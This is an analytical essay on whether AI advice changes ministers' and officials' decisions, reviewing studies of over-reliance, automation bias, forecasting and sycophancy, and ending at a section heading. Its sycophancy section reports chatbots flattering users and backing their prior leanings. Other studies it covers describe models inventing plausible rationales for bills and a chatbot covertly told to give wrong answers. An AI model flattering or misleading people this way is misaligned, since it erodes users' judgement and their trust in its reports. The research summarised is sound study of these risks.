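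A tool that would improve decisions still has to reach the people who make them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform societies over decades, as electricity did. They think separate limits apply to how fast new methods can be invented, turned into products and adopted. In the same institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compare AI to bureaucracies and markets, which also reorganised how people deal with one another. They similarly reject the idea that AI will dissolve existing institutions, and expect its effects to be messy and hard to predict.

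In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as an analogy. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came decades later, when they rearranged their factories around many small motors. A ministry that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same forms, committees and sign-offs may be making the same mistake.

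Narayanan and Kapoor added to the argument in a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't holding it up, because earlier technology had already made those parts quick. If a licensing decision takes twelve weeks and officials spend two of them drafting, an instant draft still leaves ten weeks of consultation, legal checks and waiting for a meeting. They also point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems caused by not replacing it have become obvious.

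Interest groups can deliberately slow the adoption of AI. Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act* traces a state law that began in 2023 as a bill to make automated decisions in government more accountable. Legislators added job protections, extended them to nearly every public employer in the state, and repealed the accountability rules before they took effect. The institute reads the law as barring agencies from giving AI any task their employees now do, even if nobody loses a job or pay. The institute, a free-market think tank, considers this a costly mistake, while public-sector unions might consider it a success. Either way, it is hard to explain the law by a lack of information.

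The argument from slow adoption supports a much weaker conclusion than the argument from political constraint. AI may never change ministers' decisions much if their incentives are the obstacle, but if the obstacle is slow adoption, small effects in 2026 are weak evidence about effects in 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor expect profound effects eventually, so they support the limited-effect view only for the early years.

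Ministers can also avoid much of the delay. A department may need years to change its procedures, but a minister can simply use a chatbot at home, as several already do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new AI features reach users almost instantly, but they distinguish having access to these features from making real use of them. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Ministers may not be typical users, though, and one who relies heavily on a chatbot can affect a whole department.

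Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other predictions look less safe than they did in 2025. They expected that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. By early 2026 Forethought considered AI comparable to strong human forecasters, so a small further improvement could prove the forecasting prediction wrong. AI has also beaten champion debaters at changing political opinions, though that is different from getting people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself. METR's conclusion that AI has sped up Anthropic's research makes that possibility harder to dismiss.

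### What a slow government loses

Slow adoption is harmful mainly when others adopt AI faster. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, objects that the gradual spread of past technologies doesn't show that AI will spread gradually too. It also argues that a country must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. The same reasoning applies to a government that adopts AI more slowly than the companies it regulates.

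Suppose a regulator takes a year to assess an AI model, and the developer releases a new one every three months. By the time the regulator reaches a verdict, the developer has released four newer models. If AI helps the developer release a model every six weeks, that number rises to eight or nine, even though the regulator works as fast and as carefully as before. Its officials may reason well from their evidence, but that evidence is about a model that few people still use.

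The United States government has been slow to act on AI. *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, a commentary in Mint, describes Washington as having been "concerningly disengaged" from overseeing the AI industry until very recently. The White House has now put Jay Clayton, a former US attorney, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force that will plan for threats from very advanced AI.

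Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when a developer finishes a model, so governments can step in at many points, through licensing, liability and professional rules, without keeping up with every release. This is a good answer for driverless lorries, which can't use a motorway until a minister approves them. It is weaker for a model that anyone can download, or one that a rival state uses in secret. They also want institutions to react nimbly to effects that nobody can predict, which is a lot to ask of institutions they expect to adopt AI slowly.

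The limited-effect view could be right that AI will barely change leaders' judgement, but leaders could still get worse results if the people they deal with use AI to work faster. A minister who decides exactly as well as in 2020 would do worse against a company that now prepares its case in a day.

### Better reasons for the same decisions

If interests settle most decisions, leaders will still want help explaining those decisions. So if the limited-effect view is right, AI will change how leaders justify their decisions more than which decisions they make.

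AI is already good at this work. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models the contents of 15 Romanian legislative changes and asked them to write the official explanation for each. Another AI model scored how close each answer came to the real explanation. The best three models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5, though none was among the strongest available by the end of 2026. The models did well on routine bills, such as those that put European Union rules into Romanian law, but made up plausible reasons for bills with unusual political origins.

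This is a serious fault for someone who wants to know why a bill exists, but it may be useful to a minister who has already chosen the bill and needs a respectable reason for it. Running a trial can serve the same purpose. In *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, Collins offers the "cynical take" that cities like trials partly because trials let them say "we're doing science", while putting the results into practice is less exciting.

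AI appears to have reached political argument early. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, urged members of parliament to stop writing speeches with ChatGPT after an analysis found that they were increasingly doing so, according to Tech.eu. The British government says that ministers make the final decisions. Both fit the prediction, but speeches are public and the reasoning behind a decision mostly isn't, so researchers would notice AI in speeches first even if it were changing decisions just as much.

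Reasons and decisions are also less separate than the prediction implies. Ministers have to defend their choices to parliament, the courts and the press, and they sometimes drop a plan because nobody can write a convincing case for it. If a chatbot can write one for almost any plan, that check weakens and some bad plans will survive. But opponents can use AI too, and a made-up reason that once took a researcher a week to expose might now take an afternoon. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the government publishes its evidence along with its conclusions.

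A government could test the prediction by recording what ministers intend to do before they read the advice on a decision, and what they do afterwards. It could then give some departments AI tools a year before the others. If the limited-effect view is right, advice papers from the departments with AI would cite more studies and address more objections that year, but their ministers would change their minds about as often as ministers in the other departments.

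## Does AI advice improve judgement, and do people catch its errors?

Some people expect officials to gain from AI advice on balance, while others expect them to accept its mistakes along with its insights. Researchers can test both expectations in one experiment by giving people problems with known answers, offering them advice from an AI system, and counting how often they follow the advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

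### The four outcomes of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and the person who gets it can follow it or reject it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, set out the usual names for the outcomes:

| | Person follows it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

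Over-reliance and under-reliance describe single decisions, while automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that produce them. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and an official can't tell which answers are wrong. If the official always follows the system, they will over-rely on it in five cases out of a hundred, but this isn't automation bias, because the system's accuracy justifies following it. It would be automation bias if the official had good evidence that an answer was wrong and followed it anyway. The other form of automation bias is missing a problem that the system didn't flag. This fits the table if the official treats the lack of a warning as advice that nothing is wrong.

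Algorithm aversion is a form of under-reliance in which people reject advice from an algorithm that is better than their own judgement. Experts can miss much of the benefit of AI advice this way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of radiologists whose average performance didn't improve when they got an AI system's predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the scan.

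Sixteen of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured how often people's final decisions were right, which doesn't show whether the advice changed those decisions. If an official had already decided to refuse a licence and the AI system also recommends refusing it, we can't tell from their agreement whether the official relied on the advice. Many researchers therefore ask people to decide before seeing the advice, then look only at the cases where the advice differs from that first decision. Suppose an official starts out wrong in 20 cases where the AI is right, and switches in 15 of them. The official also starts out right in 10 cases where the AI is wrong, and switches in six. The advice has produced nine more right decisions overall, but the official caught only four of the AI's 10 errors in these cases.

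Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for this kind of count, since people can trust a system simply because it agrees with them. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments studied people with no expertise in the task, and about a third used a simulated AI system instead of a real one.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) directly tested whether people catch a chatbot's errors. In their first study, 359 people answered seven reasoning problems in a university laboratory, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

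The researchers randomly assigned 121 people to work alone and gave the other 238 access to a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer to about half the problems, chosen at random, and the right answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. People with access could ask it as much as they liked, or ignore it.

People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on only a little over half of the problems, and these averages include the rest. When they did consult it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

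If people who did not consult the chatbot did as well as the group without one, the published figures imply that those who consulted it got about 92% of answers right when it was right and 19% when it was wrong. The 19% is 27 percentage points below the score of the group without a chatbot. This gap is probably a better estimate of the harm than the 79.8%, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without any help. The estimate is still rough, since people may have consulted the chatbot on the problems they found hardest.

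Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people who consulted a chatbot that was wrong gave its answer 73% of the time and corrected it 20% of the time. In the other 7% of cases, they rejected its answer but still got the problem wrong. Time pressure lowered accuracy in the second experiment, while paying people and giving them immediate feedback helped them catch more errors in the third. Even so, people did much worse when the chatbot was wrong.

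Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people who worked alone. Their confidence didn't clearly fall when the chatbot had been wrong more often. If the ratings are read as percentages, people with access overestimated their accuracy by about 26 points, and people without it by about 20. Access therefore made people slightly more accurate on average but less well calibrated. A minister might reasonably prefer an adviser who is right slightly less often but is better at recognising when they could be wrong.

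Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, and those who did better on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to. Officials might catch more or fewer errors than these participants did. They might catch more because they usually know something about their subject, and because real chatbots' mistakes aren't chosen to be tempting, as the ones in the study were. They might catch fewer because few questions that reach a minister can be checked with a minute's thought, as the bat-and-ball problem can.

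### When access helps on average

The chatbot in this study was much less reliable than the ones officials use, but the results can be used to estimate what would happen with a better one. Let *p* be the share of the chatbot's answers that are right. People with access should then get this share of problems right:

0.710*p* + 0.315(1 − *p*) = 0.315 + 0.395*p*

This is higher than the 0.458 people scored alone whenever *p* is above about 36% (0.143 ÷ 0.395). In the study, *p* was about 50%, so access raised average accuracy to about 51%, even though people missed most of the errors.

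| Share of the chatbot's answers that are right | Accuracy with access | Accuracy if people copied every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 30% |
| 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 70% | 59% | 70% |
| 90% | 67% | 90% |

Once the chatbot is right more than about 52% of the time, people would do better to copy every answer than to behave as they did in the study. If they behaved the same way with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, they would get 33 problems in 100 wrong. The chatbot would have been right on 26 of those, and in most of the 26 they wouldn't have asked it. Not asking would be the most common failure with a good chatbot, and it is a fifth outcome in addition to the four in the table.

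The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way whatever the value of *p*, but they probably wouldn't. Bengio and colleagues report that people's first experiences with an automated system strongly shape how they use it later. Someone whose chatbot was right the first 50 times would probably consult it more and check it less. In the extreme case, people would copy every answer, so their accuracy would equal *p* and the break-even point would rise from 36% to 45.8%. That is still far below what a good model can achieve on problems like these, so the assumption matters less than it seems to, as long as every mistake is equally harmful.

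Another assumption in the calculation is that people's unaided accuracy stays the same. If officials lost skill through using AI, that accuracy would fall below 45.8%, which would lower the break-even point. AI would then look more worthwhile because it had made officials less accurate on their own.

Mistakes that reach a minister vary enormously in the harm they do. Suppose the chatbot is right 95% of the time. Over 100 problems, access to it would add about 24 right answers where its advice was right and lose about 0.7 where its advice was wrong. If all mistakes were equally harmful, access would do much more good than harm. But if mistakes on the problems the chatbot gets wrong were more than about 33 times as harmful as mistakes on the others, access would do more harm than good. Treating a radar fault as a missile attack is much more than 33 times as bad as misjudging a bus fare. In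 a period of rapid change, the chatbot may also be most likely to fail on decisions with no precedent, and some of those will be the most important.

Rare errors are hard to find by testing. If a system makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 cases, a department that tests it on 500 old cases has about a 61% chance of seeing no such mistake. Its officials could then use the system for a year with good reason to trust it, and be unprepared when it fails.

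Access to AI can also do harm by leading many people to make the same error, even when it makes each person more accurate. Suppose regulators in ten countries check the same product for a dangerous flaw, and the product reaches the public only if all ten miss the flaw. If each works independently and catches it 45.8% of the time, all ten will miss it about 0.2% of the time. Now suppose they all consult one chatbot that is right 80% of the time, and respond to its answers as Shaw and Nave's participants did. Each regulator now catches the flaw 63% of the time, but the chance that all ten miss it roughly doubles to 0.5%, because a wrong answer from the chatbot makes every regulator more likely to miss it.

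Checking one chatbot's advice against another's might not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. On average, the errors of two models had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

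The comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. Some of the 0.77 correlation may reflect events that were hard to predict. Even so, a department would be wrong to treat three chatbots as three independent opinions.

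Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's release, human forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict. They moved no further than new evidence could explain, but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as its own estimate. It also compared forecasts from shortly before the release with forecasts from a few months after, when few people can have been relying on chatbots, so it is weak evidence about chatbots' influence on officials in 2026.

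### Flattering advice and people's choices

AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, could make ministers surer of whatever they already wanted to do. AlgorithmWatch's tests showed that a model may shift its answer to suit a politician, but they didn't measure what people do after reading such an answer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured this with about 1,500 American adults and 30 tasks. The tasks included investing money, sharing it with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and rating a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation.

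Each person did ten of the 30 tasks. They read each problem and said which way they were leaning. They then decided some tasks without help and others after spending two and a half to four minutes with a chatbot, which they usually told about their leaning. The chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the points it made supported the way the person was leaning, and on average it agreed with people and flattered them in every task.

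Despite this, the chatbot drew people's choices closer together. Without it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to it reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. On tasks with a right answer, it also made people slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. People also became more certain of their choices.

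Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, from fields including economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. The most likely explanation for the actual result is that even a flattering chatbot mentions things people had overlooked. Someone who is leaning towards a risky investment has probably already thought of the profits, so one sentence about the losses can matter more than three about the gains. Extra time to think doesn't seem to explain the result, because the effect was no larger on tasks that people spent longer on.

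In a third condition, the researchers made the chatbot sycophantic by telling it to help people feel confident about their leaning. The share of its points that supported their leaning rose to 77%, and the chatbot no longer had a clear effect on the gap between people's choices. This version also seems to have improved accuracy less than the ordinary one, while making people even more certain.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models with the same opening messages. All of them gave the user more support than opposition, but none favoured the user as much as the deliberately sycophantic version. Participants found that version slightly less useful, which is some evidence against the fear that competition will drive developers to make chatbots ever more flattering. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did.

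Closer agreement isn't always an improvement. Many of the tasks had no right answer, so only the accuracy results, which cover a minority of the tasks, show that people's judgement got better. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy could do more harm where a choice touches on someone's identity or ego. A minister's decision about a flagship bill is much closer to that kind of choice than a participant's decision about how to invest a few dollars, especially if the minister has already defended the bill on television.

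Several studies of attitudes and beliefs give more reason to worry. Cheng and colleagues found that people who talked to a deliberately sycophantic chatbot about a personal conflict were less willing to repair it than people who talked to one designed to do the opposite. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been better off without AI advice. In a classic reasoning task, Batista and Griffiths found that AI may strengthen people's tendency to look only for evidence that supports their guess.

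Other results were mixed. Rathje and colleagues studied four divisive political issues and found no effect from ordinary models, although more strongly sycophantic ones sometimes changed people's attitudes. In Sun and Wang's study of attitudes to driverless vehicles, people trusted a model more when it agreed with them without flattering them, but their attitudes hardly changed.

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because much of the harm appeared when researchers had made a chatbot unusually sycophantic. The benefit in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also disappeared with such a chatbot. Okumura's experiment suggests that an official can accidentally make a chatbot behave similarly just by asking it for the best case for a decision the minister has already made.

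### A person with AI, compared with AI alone

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it can show whether any of these studies is unusual. The best-known one on people working with AI, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

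The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. People who know a task well seem to judge better when to trust the AI, while people who are worse at it than the AI often overrule it when they shouldn't.

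Most of that research used AI systems that predate chatbots. In October 2026, the same team published a study of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). *AutoAnalysis* used AI agents to find and read the studies, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which means the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The interval includes the earlier figure of 0.23, so it isn't clear that the shortfall has grown.

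The 0.53 figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. It also combines accuracy with speed and creative quality, so it isn't a measure of judgement. The comparison with AI alone is based on only 54 experiments. AI agents may also have misread some papers, although a second AI system rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors.

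Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. They also found that people recruited from online crowdwork platforms gained less from AI than others did, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate how much a motivated official would gain. But these findings come from comparing different experiments, which may also have differed in other ways.

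People also improved more when the AI explained its answers. This appears to conflict with Raees and Papangelis, who report that explanations often increase over-reliance. Both findings can be true if explanations make people follow AI more often whether or not it is right. Officials using a system that is usually right would then be more accurate overall, but they would catch fewer of its errors.

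### Forecasting with AI help

Forecasting is closer to what advisers do than puzzles about bats and balls, and AI has been improving at it quickly. In Spiro's study of older models, the best one had a Brier score of 0.161, nearly twice the 0.084 scored by the combined predictions of Metaculus's human forecasters (lower is better). Vivalt (2026) reports in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* that by November 2026 AI was better than people at forecasting geopolitical events.

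Vivalt's own research shows that language models can also predict how large an effect an economic programme will have, using only the plans researchers registered in advance. They seem to do this much better than people, although the human forecasts were for a different set of studies. This could be very useful to a minister, because most proposals have never been through a trial. As Vivalt points out, when there is no trial, an AI forecast only has to be better than the one a person would otherwise make.

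When people forecast with AI's help, the results are less consistent. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate even when researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. The study didn't establish why. People may have ignored the assistant's tone and used its facts, or thought harder about the question.

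A small pilot by Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, suggests that averages like this can hide large differences. In late 2025, students and other adults in Berkeley, California, forecast real events on which people were betting at the prediction market Polymarket. The 35 people without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, and four AI models working alone averaged 0.055. Ming sorted the 42 people who had AI into three groups according to how they had used it:

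| How people used AI | Number of people | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Checked a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Went back and forth, questioning it and themselves | 9 | 0.038 |

The people with AI averaged about 0.136 overall, hardly better than the people without it. Those who used AI to check a guess did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Ming suggests that they used the model to support their reasoning instead of challenging it. The third group did better than any of the models alone. The market did slightly better than the third group, with a score of 0.035, although Ming describes the group as matching or beating the market.

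Nine people are too few to conclude much from, and Ming sorted people into groups after the forecasts, so different kinds of people may have chosen different methods. Those in the third group scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. Intelligence didn't predict accuracy among everyone with AI, whereas in Shaw and Nave's study it helped people reject wrong answers. Ming plans a larger study that would assign people to a method where possible, which is needed to find out whether officials can learn to be like the third group.

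Even when an AI forecasts better than a person, combining their forecasts might improve on the AI's alone. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that a weaker forecaster who makes different mistakes can add more to a group than a stronger one who repeats what the others already know. Suppose an AI's forecasts of economic growth have an average squared error of 1, an official's have an average squared error of 2, and neither is systematically too high or too low. If their errors are unrelated, the simple average of their forecasts has a squared error of 0.75, which is lower than the AI's. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.71, the simple average has a squared error of 1.25, and it would be best to use the AI's forecast alone. An official who reads the AI's forecast before making their own is likely to make errors that are this closely correlated with the AI's.

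More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of bakeries that used AI to help predict the next day's sales. Their forecasts improved and they threw away less food, but they also sold less. They may have baked so close to the forecast that they ran out on busy days. A health ministry that ordered vaccines the same way could forecast demand very accurately and still run short of doses in a bad winter.

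### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare AI-assisted people with. On the earlier calculation, Shaw and Nave's participants would get 67% of problems right with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time. That is 21 points higher than the 46% people got right alone, but 23 points lower than the chatbot would have scored alone. The first comparison is the relevant one if a person is going to decide anyway, and the second if the government is considering letting the system decide.

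As AI models improve, people gain more from consulting them but have less to add, and overruling them is more likely to make a decision worse. Results from 2024 may therefore underestimate how much AI can help officials and overestimate how much officials can improve on its advice. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

The kind of help also matters. Shaw and Nave's chatbot supplied an answer that people could copy without thinking. In most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, no answer was right for everyone, so the chatbot mainly gave people more to consider, and they still had to choose. A minister weighing jobs against road deaths faces a choice much like that. But an official who asks a chatbot how many jobs are at stake gets an answer that can be copied without thinking, and the minister's decision may depend on that number.

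Nearly all these experiments leave out the comparison that matters most to leaders, between advice from AI and advice from their own staff. Participants who didn't get AI usually got no help, whereas a minister has officials to consult. Suppose those officials are right 70% of the time, and the minister consults a chatbot instead, behaving as Shaw and Nave's participants did. The chatbot would then have to be right about 97% of the time, rather than 36%, before the minister was better off.

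## Do leaders and officials respond to AI as people in experiments do?

Most participants in research on AI advice are students or people paid to take part online. People in government have more training, as well as staff who can check an answer and critics who may question it later, so they might catch more of an AI system's mistakes than these participants do.

Leaders might also catch fewer AI errors than people in experiments do, because they have little time for each decision, they may be more confident than most people, and those around them often defer to them. Suppose an AI-written briefing contains a serious error, and each of the three officials who read it has a 50% chance of noticing. If each official who notices is 80% likely to tell the minister, the minister has a 78% chance of hearing about it. If the minister has already praised the briefing, and the same officials are then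 only 20% likely to speak up, that chance falls to 27%.

### Whether leaders share the public's biases

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses the largest public collection of probability estimates by national security officials, though the study did not involve AI. The 63,130 estimates came from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four defence colleges. Each person judged how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

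Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. On those statements their average Brier score would have been about 0.35, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. All 19 groups of students were overconfident, and about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took the same survey as one of the groups. These officials had strong career incentives to judge uncertainty well, but that doesn't seem to have made them better calibrated than the public.

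These were quick answers to a survey, and officials take more care over real assessments, where the evidence on overconfidence is mixed. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites one study in which 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident, and another in which 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time. Formal procedures may correct overconfidence, and sometimes overcorrect it, but leaders can skip them. Senior members of George W. Bush's administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and assumed that American forces could stabilise the country.

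Political scientists have also run many experiments twice, once on the public and once on elites such as politicians, civil servants and officers. In 2022 Joshua Kertzer gathered 162 such comparisons. After correcting for the number of comparisons, he found that the two groups reacted differently in only 19 (12%). His finding is the best-known reason to think results from the public apply to leaders.

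Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that Kertzer's result survived many checks, but that few of the experiments had clearly changed people's answers. Only 28 of the effects they examined were statistically significant among the public, and 30 among elites. If neither group reacts to a treatment, the two will look alike, which is little evidence of how they would react to a treatment that worked. Elites differed from the public in 43% of the cases where the effect on the public was significant, and in 63% of those where the effect on elites was.

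Those two percentages probably exaggerate the difference, because selecting cases where one group reacted strongly also selects cases where its reaction only looked strong by chance. But some of the elite samples had 50 people or fewer, so the experiments could easily have missed real differences. Kertzer's 12% is therefore weak evidence that a minister would react to a chatbot the way an online participant does.

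Kertzer also compared the two groups' opinions on foreign policy, which matched much more closely after he adjusted for characteristics such as age and education. In 2016, for example, the unadjusted correlation was only 0.38, but the adjusted correlation was at least 0.76 in every year he studied. A fair test of whether power or training changes how people use AI should therefore compare officials with members of the public who resemble them in other ways.

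AI could help with some of the mistakes elites make. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys from 2004 to 2024 of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A chatbot with access to opinion polls could correct that mistake in seconds, if the leader thought to ask.

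Other shortcomings have little to do with knowledge. In five experiments, Bram found local politicians, state legislators and members of the public similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

### Whether training helps people catch wrong advice

Only a few experiments have tested how people with government or military training respond to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an aircraft identification task given in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

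Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most of these ten rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right.

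Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Across all of these rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences between the two groups.

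Even those rounds include people whom the advice couldn't have misled, because with only two possible answers, anyone who started out wrong already agreed with the wrong advice. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as their practice answers, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's.

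| How often people switched to wrong AI advice | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of rounds where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Estimated share of those rounds where the first answer was right | 11% | 35% |

The last row is rough, because the practice rounds had no time limit and people probably did worse in the test. But it suggests that the cadets' advantage may have been larger than the published figures imply.

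It is less clear that the cadets were better at judging AI. The public scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing, so it was sensible, and not automation bias, for those who thought the algorithm was any good to follow it. The cadets could more often recognise the aircraft for themselves. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, but the adjustment may not have worked well, because people who are good at the task have more right answers they could switch away from but less reason to give up each one, and these two effects could cancel out.

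The figures on correct advice are even harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public did so in 45.1%, which they call algorithm aversion. But they counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. Judging by the published totals, a cadet who correctly answered "enemy", saw that the AI agreed and kept that answer was counted as rejecting the advice.

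If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, they disagreed with the AI in only about 23% of the rounds where it was right, or about 12% of all rounds. Most of the 44.4% were therefore probably rounds where the cadets already agreed with the AI. We can't tell from these figures whether cadets are as averse to AI as the public. Nor do they support the researchers' conclusion that both groups rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice.

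Trained people can reject a machine's output even when it is correct. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied instead on their own mistaken judgement.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the AI adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing, which is the best sign that they judged the AI well. Comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two.

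Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the cadets' results, and West Point does teach its students about AI. But the academy also selects its students, and about 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited finished the survey, for a small amount of course credit, and those who finished may have been more conscientious than the rest.

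The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on technology and most people's knowledge of AI has changed only slightly. But the cadets had lived with chatbots for more than two years, and people who have seen a chatbot make things up may be warier of any AI system. A new public sample could therefore have done better too.

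The public sample came from a survey of 9,000 adults by two of the same researchers, Horowitz and Kahn. They report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) that people who knew a moderate amount about AI relied on it most. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched to its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those with the most. A minister who uses a chatbot every day but doesn't know how it works might be near the middle.

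The survey compares different people, so it doesn't show that teaching ministers about AI would change how they use it. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. Switching to the AI's answer was the right choice about half the time, so the people who switched least didn't necessarily have the best judgement.

Cadets are years away from senior command, and commanders seldom identify aircraft themselves. Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel do this work, not people in the White House. That is a good reason to trust the results for a radar operator, but it makes them less relevant to a general deciding whether to retaliate. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with mid- and late-career officers.

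More experience could make some errors more likely. A system that a military chooses to use should be right much more often than the experiment's adviser, which was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a system succeed for ten years may be less prepared for its first serious mistake than a cadet who has just started using it.

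### Whether officials trust an algorithm more than a person

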